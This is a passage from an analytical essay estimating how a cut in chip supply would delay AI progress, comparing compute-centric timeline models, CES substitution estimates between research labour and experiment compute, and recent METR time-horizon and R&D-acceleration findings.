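The delays would also be longer if extra compute has diminishing returns, as the flattening at the top of the Llama and Qwen lines might suggest. In an alternative version, the researchers let the elasticity fall as compute grows. This version fitted the data slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, and delayed one-week tasks at 50% reliability by seven years instead of two. A little curvature, which is hard to estimate precisely from 30 data points, can therefore affect the delay more than the spending projection does.

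### What the forecast leaves out

Chips are the only research input in the main version of this model. In an appendix, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker add human researchers, using an earlier estimate from Ho and Whitfill that gives researchers about two thirds of the weight. They assume that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year even if its compute slows. Halving compute growth then reduces growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The reduction depends on how fast compute was growing initially, and the same formula gives about 41% if compute was tripling each year, as in the running example.

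Although researchers have most of the weight and compute has only a third, compute accounts for most of the growth because staff numbers have grown much more slowly. Training compute also raises the time horizon directly, even without better algorithms.

But the appendix covers only human researchers. If AI systems could do the research themselves, the supply of researchers might grow much faster than 1.6-fold a year, and better algorithms would produce better AI researchers, which would find still better algorithms. Forecasters call the extreme version a software-only singularity because progress accelerates without new hardware. The researchers say the main model excludes this by assumption, and they intend the forecast to hold only until such an acceleration begins.

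The model leaves out the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which is a large omission when the shock is to chips. People who expect AI to take over most AI research soon would say this is the one thing that could make up for the missing chips. Others think experiments are the real bottleneck, since AI researchers would still have to wait for results however many of them there were. Whitfill and his co-authors adopt the second view for the forecast because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple. That is a reasonable modeling choice, but it isn't evidence against the first view.

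The fixed split between training and experiments is a smaller problem. The researchers show that their result also holds when the split changes, if compute is divided between experiments and training in proportion to their returns. Returns of about 0.95 for experiments and 1 for training would mean a nearly even split, but their alternative version of the forecast assumes that training gets only a tenth of the compute. A company with such an uneven split could keep its models' time horizons growing for a while by moving chips from experiments to final training runs, even as its total compute grew more slowly.

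### Whether growth has stayed constant

The first of the two regularities has come under strain since the forecast appeared. In January, METR (2026) published new time-horizon estimates based on 228 tasks instead of 170. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time was still about 196 days. Since 2023 it was 131 days, and since 2024 only 89:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
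| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 3.6× |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 6.9× |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17× |

If growth in the time horizon is a fixed multiple of growth in compute, then compute growth must have sped up by the same proportion. A company that had been tripling its compute every year would have had to start increasing it about elevenfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that chip sales have grown more slowly since 2023. A single company can increase its compute faster than the market grows by taking a larger share of the chips, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large acceleration.

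Some of the acceleration may come from the measurements. METR says the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks, and the older set gave a doubling time since 2024 of 109 days rather than 89. Only five of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more have measured human times, and the rest rely on estimates. Still, 109 days is far below 196, so the new tasks can't explain all of the acceleration. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation and found that the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR may also have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, a possible bias that remained untested.

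A more serious problem is that equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. An AI can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this easy range at about the time the trend seemed to speed up. METR estimates a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025.

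That accounts for some of the acceleration, but progress has also been fast beyond the easy stretch. METR estimates a time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This implies that the time horizon doubled about every 113 days, although the estimates for both models have wide margins of error. The same finding also complicates the theory, because if difficulty isn't linear in the logarithm of human time, the elasticity ε may not be constant over the full range. A forecast that assumes it is constant could be wrong in either direction.

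Companies may also have found a new use for compute. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist noted that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast on an index of benchmark scores in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models had a similar speed-up in late 2025. The comment suggests that both may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers, and that Anthropic adopted it later. If so, the relationship between compute and capability changed partway through the period that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used to estimate it. Progress could still depend on chips as much as they assume, but their multiplier would be out of date.

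The possibility that AI is already speeding up research is the harder challenge for the compute-only model. METR studied this at Anthropic for 11 weeks and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November 2026. The blogger thezvi quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and thought the use of AI in research probably accounted for most of the current acceleration.

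These findings are uncertain. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

Even if we accept the acceleration, the finding about training compute is little evidence for or against Jones's law, in which experiment compute drives algorithmic progress. Tadepalli argues that as AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to buy more compute for experiments, since the extra ideas would otherwise have gone untested. Taking this into account, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. That estimate depends on a model in which labour and compute both contribute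 to progress, so it doesn't confirm the compute-only version, but it suggests that much of the speedup that seems to come from AI may come from running more experiments on more chips.

According to findings that thezvi quotes, METR saw no sign that a shortage of experiment compute would hold Anthropic back over the following year, though it wasn't confident about this. However, Anthropic was not facing a chip shock. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a shortage that limited experiments would also limit the supply of these AI researchers.

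## Models in which researchers and compute both produce progress

Most recent timeline models fall between the two assumptions. In these models, algorithmic efficiency rises through research, and research needs both labour and chips. A chip shock directly reduces only the supply of chips, so the delay in the running example is between 1.5 and 3 years. The length of the delay depends mainly on how much weight the model gives to labour and whether labour keeps growing while compute doesn't.

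### The delay with two inputs

Write N for research labour. The simplest extension of Jones's law replaces experiment compute with a mixture of the two inputs:

dS/dt = θ × N^α × X^(1−α) × S^(1−β).

In a Cobb–Douglas function, the speed of research is proportional to L^α × C^(1 − α), where L is labour, C is experiment compute, and the labour weight α lies between 0 and 1. A 1% increase in labour speeds up research by α%, and a 1% increase in experiment compute speeds it up by (1 − α)%, however scarce either input becomes. Research speed depends only on compute when α is 0 and only on labour when α is 1. In the second case, a chip shock does not affect algorithmic progress as long as companies keep hiring.

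In the running example, let β be 1 and let labour triple every year, as compute does. Without a shock S then triples every year too, whatever α is. A freeze of L years leaves the logarithm of X short of its old path by g_C × L. The research mixture falls short by (1 − α) × g_C × L, and so, in the long run, does the logarithm of S. Training compute has its own shortfall of g_C × L. Effective compute is therefore behind by

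(2 − α) × g_C × L,

and after the freeze it grows at 2 × g_C a year, so

delay = L × (2 − α) / 2.

That gives about 2.0 years for a three-year freeze if α is 0.67, and 2.6 years if α is 0.25. The formula ignores the research done early in the freeze, but solving the full equation for the five-year milestone gives the same delays to the nearest tenth of a year:

| Labour weight α | S after the three-year freeze | Delay if hiring continues | Delay if hiring freezes too |
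|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 | 3.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 0.25 | 6.1 | 2.6 years | 3.0 years |
| 0.67 | 13.1 | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 1 | 27 | 1.5 years | 3.0 years |

In the last column, every input loses three years of growth, so the delay is three years whatever the labour weight. If hiring slows only partly, the delay falls in between. With α at 0.67 and staff growing 1.7-fold a year during the freeze instead of threefold, the delay is 2.5 years.

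Hiring could well slow, because a war over Taiwan would probably frighten investors and companies would have less reason to hire. If staff tripled every year for three years while the number of chips stayed fixed, each researcher would have one twenty-seventh as much compute as before. In the equation above, an extra researcher would then add about a third as much to research as before if α is 0.67, and about a twelfth as much if α is 0.25. A company might still want those researchers, particularly if a rival would otherwise hire them, but it would hardly pay them today's salaries.

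The assumption that labour triples every year is also too high if labour means people. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker put the growth of OpenAI's staff at 1.6-fold a year. If labour has always grown that slowly, compute must have produced more of the past progress than the weights imply. If α stays at 0.67 and β is adjusted so that S still triples without a shock, the delay is about 2.3 years instead of 2.0. Labour grows as fast as compute only if AI systems supply much of it, and most of the models below mainly describe how that comes about.

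### The Full Takeoff Model

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) described the first of these models in detail. Davidson calls it the Full Takeoff Model, and it is the updated model whose median date was 2043. It estimates how long AI takes to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive work to being able to automate all of it.

The model has three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, each combines capital, labour and effective compute using a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, in which a parameter ρ sets how well one input can replace another. At ρ = 0 the function is Cobb–Douglas, and as ρ falls below zero the inputs become stronger complements.

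For software research, physical compute for experiments replaces capital, and people do the remaining tasks until AI can. If AI takes over half of those tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles the work done on each task. Having far more AI workers than people raises output further, but the tasks people still do increasingly limit it. With Davidson's best guess of −0.5 for ρ, unlimited AI labour on half the tasks raises output at most eightfold. Experiments are a separate bottleneck that no amount of AI labour removes.

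In this model, a chip shock would therefore slow software progress by limiting experiments and the supply of AI workers, and it would also reduce training compute. Human labour would make up for little of this. Davidson modelled it as growing about 20% a year, rising to 25% once the world "wakes up" to AI's economic potential. He also estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research had produced about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Together these imply that people alone would double algorithmic efficiency about every 2.2 years, which is much slower than any current measurement.

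### A model driven by research budgets

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) has a similar purpose but simplifies the research step. Its equation for algorithmic efficiency is

g_S = θ × I^0.14 / S^0.32,

where I is the money spent on software research. A further term slows progress as efficiency approaches a ceiling. The exponent on spending is the product of two estimates. One is a return of about 0.4 to human labour, which rests largely on data from the chess program Stockfish, and the other is a rough figure of 0.35 for how much additional research labour additional money buys. Doubling the budget makes algorithms improve only about 10% faster.

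GATE's equation for algorithmic progress uses total research spending, without separating labour from experiment compute, so losing chips has no direct effect on it. The default starting budget of $5 billion a year also excludes chips, since it is 50,000 researchers multiplied by a salary of $100,000. A shock would still have some indirect effect, because fewer AI workers would mean lower economic output and less money to divide between research and everything else. A modeller could also represent the shortage by making each research dollar buy less, but even if it bought only a tenth as much, progress would at first slow by just 28%. GATE therefore responds to a chip shortage much like a model in which algorithmic progress is independent of the chip supply, although it uses the same type of equation as the models that predict a long delay.

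GATE's treatment of rebuilding is also odd in this setting. The model makes rapid expansion of the chip stock expensive, depending on how many chips are added relative to the number already installed. At the default settings, doubling the stock in a year costs ten times the ordinary price of the added chips. If a war destroyed half the installed chips, adding the same number of chips as before would cost 39 times the ordinary price, even with every factory intact. GATE doesn't model the loss of a factory, so a user would have to represent it by raising the cost parameters by hand.

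Epoch AI describes GATE's outputs as conditional forecasts that are most useful for qualitative dynamics, and warns that the numbers are much less reliable. If a forecaster used GATE to estimate the delay from a cut in chip supply, the result would mostly reflect the decision to measure research in dollars.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) does separate the inputs. It forecasts when AI will fully automate a company's coding, then its research, and what happens afterwards. Its central equations are

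E = C × S,

F = (a × (X^ζ)^ρ + (1 − a) × (N^λ)^ρ)^(1/ρ),

dS/dt = T × F × S^(1−β).

E is effective compute. F is experiment throughput, the amount of experimental work the company completes. It depends on experiment compute X and coding labour N, and a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on compute. The exponent ζ is the return to compute, 0.65 by default, so doubling experiment compute raises its contribution by 57%. The exponent λ, about 0.5, is the return to labour and reflects how much coders get in each other's way when they work in parallel. The parameter ρ, with a median of about −0.155, sets how easily compute and labour can substitute for each other. T is research taste, which is how good researchers are at choosing experiments and learning from them. β is the difficulty exponent from Jones's law.

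Coding labour has an equation of its own, because it includes AI:

N = (∫ G_i^(−2) di)^(−1/2), with G_i = H_i + η_i × K_i.

The integral runs over all coding tasks i. H_i is the human labour on a task, K_i is the compute that runs AI coders on it, and η_i is how much work those coders do per unit of compute. η_i is zero until effective compute reaches the level at which AI can do the task, and rises from there. The exponent of −2 means that extra labour on one task does little to make up for a shortage on another.

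Because ρ is negative, experiment compute limits how much faster research can go, even with infinitely many coders. The 90% interval for this maximum speedup runs from a factor of 2 to about 200. The AI Futures Project expects further improvements in coding to matter less and less once coding is fully automated, because the company runs short of compute for experiments.

For a shock the size of the running example, though, ρ = −0.155 is close enough to zero that the model behaves almost like a Cobb–Douglas function (ρ = 0). By the end of the freeze, experiment compute is 1/27 of its old path. If coding labour stays on its old path and the two inputs would otherwise have had equal weight, experiment throughput falls to 31% of what it would have been, compared with 34% at ρ = 0. If the two inputs were strong complements, with ρ = −2, it would fall to about 16%. The delay formula above should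 therefore be a fair guide if the default ρ is roughly right, but it would understate the delay if chips are much harder to replace.

The assumption that coding labour stays on its old path is the weaker part of that calculation. The model divides a company's compute between training, experiments and AI coders in fixed proportions, so a chip shock cuts all three. The shock also makes AI workers less capable than they would otherwise be, because both the share of coding tasks that AI can do and its research taste rise with effective compute, which grows more slowly when training runs stop growing. The median researcher has a taste of 1 and the top one in a thousand about 3.7. AI systems replace the people whose taste they exceed, so the shock delays that replacement.

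In most of the project's simulations, software contributes the majority of the progress toward human-level AI. This reduces the delay from a chip shock only if software progress continues without the chips.

The model may overstate how much progress depends on compute, because it doesn't account for companies shifting towards research that needs fewer experiments. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the model, gives this as one reason why progress might be faster than the model predicts once coding is fully automated, since a company with a vast supply of AI labour could choose projects that use more labour and less compute.

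### Kwa's eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, many of them informed guesses. Thomas Kwa reduced it to eight in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026. His model has two equations:

dS/dt = (N / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β),

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E_hac)).

N is human labour only, and f is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the rest, so their labour on each remaining task is N / (1 − f), which is twice N at 50% automation and 100 times N at 99%. C is the company's compute, and represents both training compute and experiment compute. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and compute, and β is again the difficulty exponent. In the second equation, σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. E_hac is the effective compute at which AI can do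 half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises as effective compute grows. Across Kwa's range for v, raising automation from 50% to 73% takes between about 4 and 67 times as much effective compute.

Kwa gives labour between 12% and 35% of the combined weight α + ζ, so the value of 0.25 in the delay table is near the middle of his range. In his baseline, human labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows 10% a year. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, after which its growth gradually slows. His median estimate for when AI can do 99% of research tasks is 2032.

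The labour share has little effect on that date, much less than the difficulty exponent or the speed of automation. Kwa's explanation is that both inputs are growing quickly, labour through automation and compute through purchases, so shifting weight between them doesn't change the total much.

This holds for his baseline but not for a supply shock. In the running example, when labour and compute both triple every year, AI reaches the milestone in exactly five years at every value of α. If compute stays fixed, it takes between 6.5 and 8 years, depending on α. A sensitivity analysis that assumes plentiful chips can therefore make a parameter look unimportant when it would matter a good deal in a shortage.

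Kwa doesn't simulate a shock, but his equations are simple enough to try one. With each range set to its midpoint, they give 99% automation about seven years after the model's start in January 2026, close to his own median. If compute is frozen for the first three years and then follows its original path three years late, with human hiring unchanged, 99% automation is delayed by about 2.9 years.

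That is longer than the 2.6 years from the delay formula, even though human labour doubles every year during the freeze, because the shock also slows automation. After three years AI can do about 59% of research tasks, compared with 88% without the shock, so each person does the work of 2.5 people instead of nearly nine. Algorithmic efficiency grows about 12-fold rather than 80-fold. Much of the apparently rapid growth in labour in Kwa's baseline is growth in effective compute, counted a second time through f.

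Even 2.9 years may be slightly optimistic within this framework, because Kwa assumes that once AI can do a task, enough copies are always running to do it faster than people could. He bases the number of copies on C × S, which assumes that the compute needed to run a model falls at the same rate as the compute needed to train one. The assumption that there are enough copies is fairly safe while chips are plentiful. In the frozen version, however, C × S grows only about 12-fold in three years while the human staff grows eightfold, which leaves a much smaller margin. If the shock also destroyed installed chips, there might not be enough copies.

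### AI labour as a use of chips

The delay formula assumed that a chip shock leaves research labour unchanged, which is reasonable for human researchers but not for AI systems that do research, because they run on chips. Davidson's model caps the share of the world's compute that runs AI for software research at about 20%, and those chips can't train a model or run an experiment at the same time.

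The extreme case is easy to work out. Suppose AI systems do all the research labour, and that their number is proportional to C × S, since better algorithms let the same chips run more of them. Experiment compute is a fixed share of C. Then N^α × X^(1−α) becomes

(C × S)^α × C^(1−α) = C × S^α,

and the equation for algorithmic progress, leaving out constants, is

dS/dt = C × S^(1 + α − β).

The exponent on chips is now 1, whatever the labour weight α. A high α no longer protects research from a chip shortage, because labour and experiments both need chips. Instead, α offsets the difficulty exponent, because better algorithms now add to the supply of researchers.

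With a fixed stock of chips, progress slows if α is less than β, as under Jones's law, because ideas still get harder to find faster than the supply of AI researchers grows. If α equals β, efficiency grows at a constant rate. If α exceeds β, progress accelerates, which is the software-only singularity. Similarly, in the AI Futures Model, progress accelerates without more chips if research taste doubles more than β times for each doubling of effective compute. Lifland's parameter choices imply a 38% chance of this.

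The equation suggests that a chip shock would matter even to people who expect a software-only singularity. Suppose α equals β and S initially triples every year. If chips also triple every year, the growth rate of S triples annually, and AI reaches the running example's milestone after about 2.1 years. If chips are frozen for three years, S still grows 27-fold in that time, as it does under independent progress, but AI takes 4.7 years to reach the milestone. The delay is about 2.7 years, compared with 1.5 under independent progress, because progress would have been speeding up without the shock.

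Stronger feedback shortens the delay, but less than one might expect. If α exceeds β by 0.2, the wait rises from about 1.5 years to 3.7, a delay of 2.2 years. Both cases are extreme because they assume that AI does all research from the first day and that algorithmic efficiency has no ceiling. In both, the speed of research at any given level of efficiency is proportional to the number of chips, so progress would continue during the shortage but fall far behind where it would have been with the missing chips.

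## How much research slows when compute is cut

Forecasters who agree that research needs chips still disagree about how much a loss of compute would slow it. If a company kept all its researchers but lost 90% of its experiment compute, its research might fall to a tenth of its old pace or to about half, depending on how well the researchers' time could substitute for the missing experiments.

### A tenfold cut

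The usual formula for such a trade-off is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

F = (a × X^ρ + (1 − a) × N^ρ)^(1/ρ).

F is research output, a is the weight on compute, and ρ, as before, sets how well experiment compute X and research labour N can replace each other. Both inputs start at 1, so F does too. At ρ = 1 the inputs are interchangeable and F is their weighted average. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas, X^a × N^(1−a), and when ρ is very negative, output depends almost entirely on whichever input is scarcer.

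Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ. A σ above 1 means the inputs are substitutes, and a σ below 1 means they are complements.

Now cut X to 0.1, leave N at 1 and give the two inputs equal weights. Under Cobb–Douglas, research output falls to 0.1^0.5, or 32% of its old level. At ρ = −0.2, X^ρ is 1.58, the average of 1.58 and 1 is 1.29, and raising 1.29 to the power of −5 gives 28%. At ρ = −2, X^ρ is 100, the average is 50.5, and output falls to 14%. The same formula also gives the effect of adding labour while compute stays fixed:

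| ρ | σ | Output with a tenth of the compute | Output with ten times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32% | 3.2× | no ceiling |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 28% | 2.8× | 32× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 24% | 2.4× | 5.7× |
| −1 | 0.5 | 18% | 1.8× | 2× |
| −2 | 0.33 | 14% | 1.4× | 1.4× |

Most of the literature covers the last two columns, because researchers want to know whether millions of AI systems doing research could set off a software-only singularity on a fixed stock of chips. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* guessed that abundant AI labour would make progress 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed their uncertainty. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour replaces human labour and leaves experiment compute as a bottleneck to future research.

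A halt in chip deliveries is fairly close to the case studied in that paper, since labour can keep growing while compute stays fixed. If labour and compute are strong complements, extra researchers then add very little, but research goes no slower than today. Losing data centres reduces compute itself, and the same complementarity then slows research far below today's pace. At ρ = −2, ten times the labour raises research output by 41%, while cutting compute to a tenth lowers it by 86%.

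The exact value of ρ matters much less for a shock than for a singularity. Lowering ρ from 0 to −0.2 reduces the ceiling on research speed from infinity to about 32 times today's pace, but it changes the output left after a tenfold compute cut by only four percentage points. If we treat the interviewees' guesses of 2 and 20 as ceilings, they imply a ρ of −1 and −0.23, and a tenfold cut would leave 18% and 27% of output, respectively.

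*how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a LessWrong post, models a tenfold cut. Its author gives experiment compute almost all the weight in research effort, so output falls to little more than a tenth whatever the value of ρ. The author thinks a real cut would probably slow progress somewhat more than the model estimates, because researchers sometimes have to start from scratch, which takes much longer with less compute.

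The AI Futures Model predicts a smaller slowdown. Because the model has diminishing returns to compute, a cut in compute to 0.1 of its previous level enters the formula as a cut to 0.22. With equal weights and the model's median ρ, research output falls to 45% of its previous level. The project's earlier model did not include experiment compute. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), adding it pushed back the forecast date for a superhuman coder by about one year, out of a total revision of five years. That revision assumed compute would keep growing, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a sudden cut.

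These calculations hold labour constant, which is becoming less realistic as AI, which also runs on compute, does more of the work. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If labour and experiment compute both fell tenfold, output would fall to 10% of its previous level at any value of ρ.

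### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research. They assembled 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on prices. If compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that wants to do its research at the lowest cost will buy more compute per researcher, and the size of its response shows how well compute replaces labour:

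ln(X/N) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant,

where w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute.

Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies increased their compute per employee more than proportionately. The resulting estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, was 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. If the two have equal weights, a tenfold cut in compute would leave 46% of research output.

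Whitfill and Wu's second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. It counts how many such experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments rather than wages, so they presumably couldn't easily replace experiments with researchers. This version estimates σ at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

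Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two results. The first version has better data, but if it were right, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the estimate of σ, and the estimate changed completely.

The weakest input is research compute, which companies don't publish. Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a report in The Information about OpenAI's spending in 2024. A different constant ratio would give the same σ, but if the ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong. The second version is affected most, because the assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the close fit (an R² of 0.98) is not much evidence for the model.

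The first version is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make the inputs complements but is within the margin of error of Cobb–Douglas (σ = 1). Using only data from 2020 onwards gave 1.49. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, which is hard to accept for the 0.89. The second version gave values near or below zero in every check. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

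Even in the second version, a chip shock wouldn't necessarily slow research. The number of near-frontier experiments is the ratio of research compute to training compute, so if a shock cuts both by the same factor, the number stays the same and the model, taken literally, predicts no slowdown. A freeze in chip deliveries would also leave algorithmic progress on its old path, provided the ratio would have stayed constant without the shock. Research would slow only if experiments shrank relative to the models they were meant to inform, for instance because a company kept its largest training run at full size and made the whole cut in its experiments.

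### Davidson's case against a strict bottleneck

In his Full Takeoff Model, Davidson treats experiments as a bottleneck, but he later argued in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) that it is probably a weak one. He was responding to Epoch AI, which had cited an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing (a ρ of about −0.4) as a guide to AI research.

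When ρ is negative, the labour term in the CES formula shrinks towards zero as labour grows without limit. With equal weights, output therefore approaches 2^(1/|ρ|) times its starting level, or about six times at ρ = −0.4. Davidson had heard that estimates for the wider economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit the speedup to between roughly 2 and 100 times. He thought a limit below 10 implausible and had doubts even about a limit of 30, which corresponds to a ρ of roughly −0.2. His best guess for AI research was therefore a ρ between −0.2 and 0.

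Nobody has measured what an enormous number of researchers could do with today's chips, so this estimate is a judgement informed by conversations with people in the field. But the estimates differ little for a tenfold cut in compute. Under Davidson's range, research output falls to between 28% and 32% of its original level, and under the manufacturing figure it falls to 24%.

Several of Davidson's arguments also apply to a shortage. A company with too few chips could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop failing ones early. It could also put more effort into work that needs little compute, such as scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks). Davidson argues that progress needs only one route that isn't short of compute, whereas the CES formula assumes that every route needs the scarce input.

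Davidson's argument from intelligence applies less well to a chip shock. Manufacturing estimates describe the effect of hiring more workers, but he expects AI researchers to become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. A chip shock doesn't improve the researchers a company already has, and it delays the arrival of better AI researchers.

How much a cut slows research also depends on how long researchers have had to adjust. Studies of longer periods tend to find higher values of ρ, and Davidson cites Jones's suggestion that firms need time to invent production methods suited to a new mix of inputs. Davidson argues that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work within days or weeks. People would presumably take longer, so research could slow more in the first months after a shock than a long-run value of ρ suggests. Most estimates also come from settings in which the ratio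 of labour to capital varied only about twofold. Davidson uses this to question forecasts of a bottleneck, but it is equally a reason to doubt the table's percentages for a tenfold cut.

Davidson also rejects the idea that only near-frontier experiments matter. Over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than before. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. This is a fairly strong objection to Whitfill and Wu's second version, which treats the number of near-frontier experiments as constant. Researchers may have compensated by learning to extrapolate from smaller runs, but that would support Davidson's broader argument.

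Kwa's model for METR sets ρ at zero, the top of Davidson's range. Lifland had told Kwa that the AI Futures Model doesn't use zero because a fixed number of researchers would then make unlimited progress if they had unlimited compute. Kwa found this implication less implausible than Lifland did. He also thought the choice of ρ made little difference, because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period he models. It makes some difference at the upper end, where a hundredfold cut in compute, with equal weights on labour and compute, leaves 10% of research output if ρ is zero and 7% if ρ is −0.15.

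### The weights on labour and compute

Unless ρ is very low, the result depends more on the weights than on ρ. This table gives the output left after a tenfold cut in experiment compute:

| Weight on labour | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 47% | 41% | 17% |
| 0.50 | 32% | 28% | 14% |
| 0.33 | 21% | 19% | 12% |
| 0.12 | 13% | 13% | 11% |

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives the best-documented estimate of the weights, inferred from OpenAI's budget. If an extra dollar of compute produced more research than an extra dollar of salary, a company would move money from salaries to compute until an extra dollar produced the same amount of research on either. At that point, a 1% increase in an input raises output by 1% times that input's share of total spending, so spending shares can serve as the weights.

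OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, so compute was 59% of the total. When Ho and Whitfill counted only research staff, added equity and used a broader measure of research spending, compute's share rose to about 75%. They used the average, 0.67, as the weight on compute, which leaves about 0.33 for labour. A forecaster who swapped the two weights by mistake would get a shorter delay. With equal growth rates and continued hiring, the three-year freeze in the running example delays AI by 2.5 years if labour's weight is 0.33 and by 2.0 years if it is 0.67.

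Kwa describes his parameters, including a range of 0.12 to 0.35 for labour's weight, as educated guesses based on other timeline models and asking around. Ho and Whitfill's range for compute implies a labour weight of 0.25 to 0.41, which overlaps with Kwa's range. Under Cobb–Douglas, a tenfold cut in compute leaves 21% of research output at the midpoint of Ho and Whitfill's range (0.33) and 17% at the midpoint of Kwa's (about 0.24).

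Part of the remaining gap may come from how compute is classified, because it is unclear how much of a company's compute goes into research. The Information's report implies that OpenAI spent three times as much on training as on research compute in 2024. This seems to conflict with Josh You's estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of its research and development compute. You counts any training that didn't directly affect the weights of a public product as an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues also cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for the OLMo 3 family of open models. The OpenAI figures may be compatible if much of the spending classed as training went into runs that never became products.

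Labour's weight depends heavily on how costs are counted. If OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute and $3 billion on training, and 90% of the total was for experiments, then experiments cost $3.6 billion. With $700 million in salaries, labour's weight is roughly 16%. But salaries leave out equity, which is a large part of pay at these companies. If salary is 40% of total compensation, as Whitfill and Wu assume, labour's weight rises to 33%. These two estimates alone cover most of Kwa's range.

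Spending shares have other weaknesses as evidence. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a company doesn't minimise its costs, its budget only shows what it believes about the value of each input. If OpenAI couldn't get all the chips it wanted at the going price, an extra dollar of compute would have been worth more than an extra dollar of salary, and its budget would understate compute's weight. The shares also indicate only the effects of small changes in compute. If ρ is −2, a 1% cut in compute initially lowers output by 0.67%, but after the company has lost nine tenths of its compute, cutting the remainder by 1% lowers output by more than 0.99%.

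You's estimate also means that if a company lost half its compute and cancelled every final training run, its compute for experiments would still fall from 90% of the original total to 50%, a cut of 44%.

### What a better experiment would look like

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies should give research teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute. Ho and Whitfill similarly propose giving researchers random compute budgets and measuring how much they innovate. Random allocation would avoid the main problem with company records, which is that wages, chip prices, staff numbers and training runs all changed together.

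The experiment would need to include some very large cuts to be informative about a chip shock. If compute's weight is 0.67, halving a team's compute leaves it with 63% of its output at ρ = 0 and 58% at ρ = −2, and research results are probably too noisy to reveal the difference. Cutting compute to a tenth leaves 21% at ρ = 0 and 12% at ρ = −2. The teams would also need enough time to change how they work, because the long-run effect might be smaller.

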